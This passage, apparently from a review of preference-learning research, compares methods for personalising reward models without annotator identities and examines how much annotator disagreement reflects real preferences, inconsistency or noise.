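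### Learning from an anonymous crowd

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) presents P3L, a method meant to personalize rewards using comparisons that don't record who made them. P3L was designed for control tasks such as driving and robotics, and all its users are simulated. An encoder turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. For every comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's, and it finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user answers some questions, and P3L gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers. The weighted directions form a personal reward, which P3L uses to train a policy.

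A second version uses identities to train the encoder. The comparison also included a single reward model and Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an earlier method that needs identities. In the kitchen tests, each user wanted a robot to do one particular task, such as opening the microwave.

| Kitchen test | Single reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks: choices predicted | 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
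| Two tasks: success rate | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| Four tasks: choices predicted | 55% | 52% | 78% | 72% |
| Four tasks: success rate | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

The anonymous version predicts choices well, but in the kitchen it rarely produces the behaviour the user wants. It did better when a robot arm reached for one of four targets. There it predicted 94% of choices, slightly more than the version with identities, but its policies scored 28.6 points, compared with 31.7 for the other version.

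The anonymous version may also learn less from the crowd than its name suggests. If two people prefer different trajectories from the same pair, their differences are equal and opposite. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions, treats opposite differences alike, except that it first subtracts the average difference. The anonymous encoder doesn't use the preferences. The directions therefore depend mainly on which trajectories people saw, and most of the information about preferences must come from the new user's answers. The method doesn't need identities in training, but it does need to link those answers to one person when it is used.

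### The same person in different contexts

The missing-observation explanation takes several forms in language data. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists ambiguous tasks, unclear guidelines, fatigue and presentation order among the causes of disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three could have the same values and each answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions would address it, whereas giving each annotator a personal reward model would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in taste.

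A question can leave out details needed to choose between answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but some people answer 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study used 107 prompts with three responses each. Three people from a group of 20 Malaysians judged each prompt, marking whether each response was acceptable without having to pick the best one. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

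This supports the point in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a forced choice can hide that someone has no strict preference. It is weaker evidence that the responses reflect distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, almost exactly the observed figure. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence of distinct points of view.

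If the dataset records the context, a model can let preferences vary with it. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, March 2026) presents such a method, using route choice as its example. Drivers may ignore a recommended route because of personal preference or because they know the roads. The method represents both with a probability distribution over the cost that drivers attach to each road, given the road's recorded features. It learns from the share of drivers who use each road, so the data need not identify individual drivers, but they must include many choices in each context.

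In a simulated ride service, they used the distribution to assign drivers to riders while accounting for risk. The squared difference between predicted and actual average costs was 2.4 to 114 times smaller than with a planner that used drivers' exact average preferences but ignored risk. Because the errors are squared, the largest improvement means average costs were about 11 times closer to the prediction. The simulation drew new costs for each driver on every trip, so the test included no lasting differences between drivers.

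### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection in an April 2026 paper. Some annotations may express no preference at all, because people asked for an opinion often give one even if they have none. Others express a preference that the annotator made up on the spot and might not repeat. Neither a personal reward nor a fuller description of the situation would explain these answers.

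The researchers searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. Some of the inconsistent ratings may also have an explanation that was missed. For example, a different score would be reasonable if the greeting appeared beside a better response on one occasion and a worse one on another.

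They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Among 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning, 17% differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign that inconsistency makes judgements too lenient. But an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce some of this pattern. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

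*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, the expected agreement would be 68%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

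By the same arithmetic, if 80% of answers favour one response, two randomly chosen answers differ 32% of the time. If one person's repeated answers to the same question also differ that often, a company that divided the annotators into a majority type and a minority type would be fitting noise.

### Who has to be identifiable

The methods need different information about who gave each answer.

| Method | Needs identity? | Tested on |
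|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | No | Chatbot responses |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, or at least answers grouped by type of person | Simulated choices and food choices |
| VPL | Yes, in training | Simulated driving and robots |
| P3L with identities | Yes | Simulated driving and robots |
| P3L, anonymous | Only for the new user | Simulated driving and robots |
| Hudson and colleagues | No, but it needs recorded context | Simulated route choices |
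| Consistency checks by Ghafouri and colleagues | Yes, with repeated questions | Ratings of chatbot responses and prompts |

Few public datasets let an analyst compare how much people disagree with each other with how much one person's answers vary when a question is repeated. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that PRISM assigns only one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 omits annotators' identities. MultiPref is more useful for comparing people because each of its 10,461 comparisons has two crowdworker judgements and two expert judgements.
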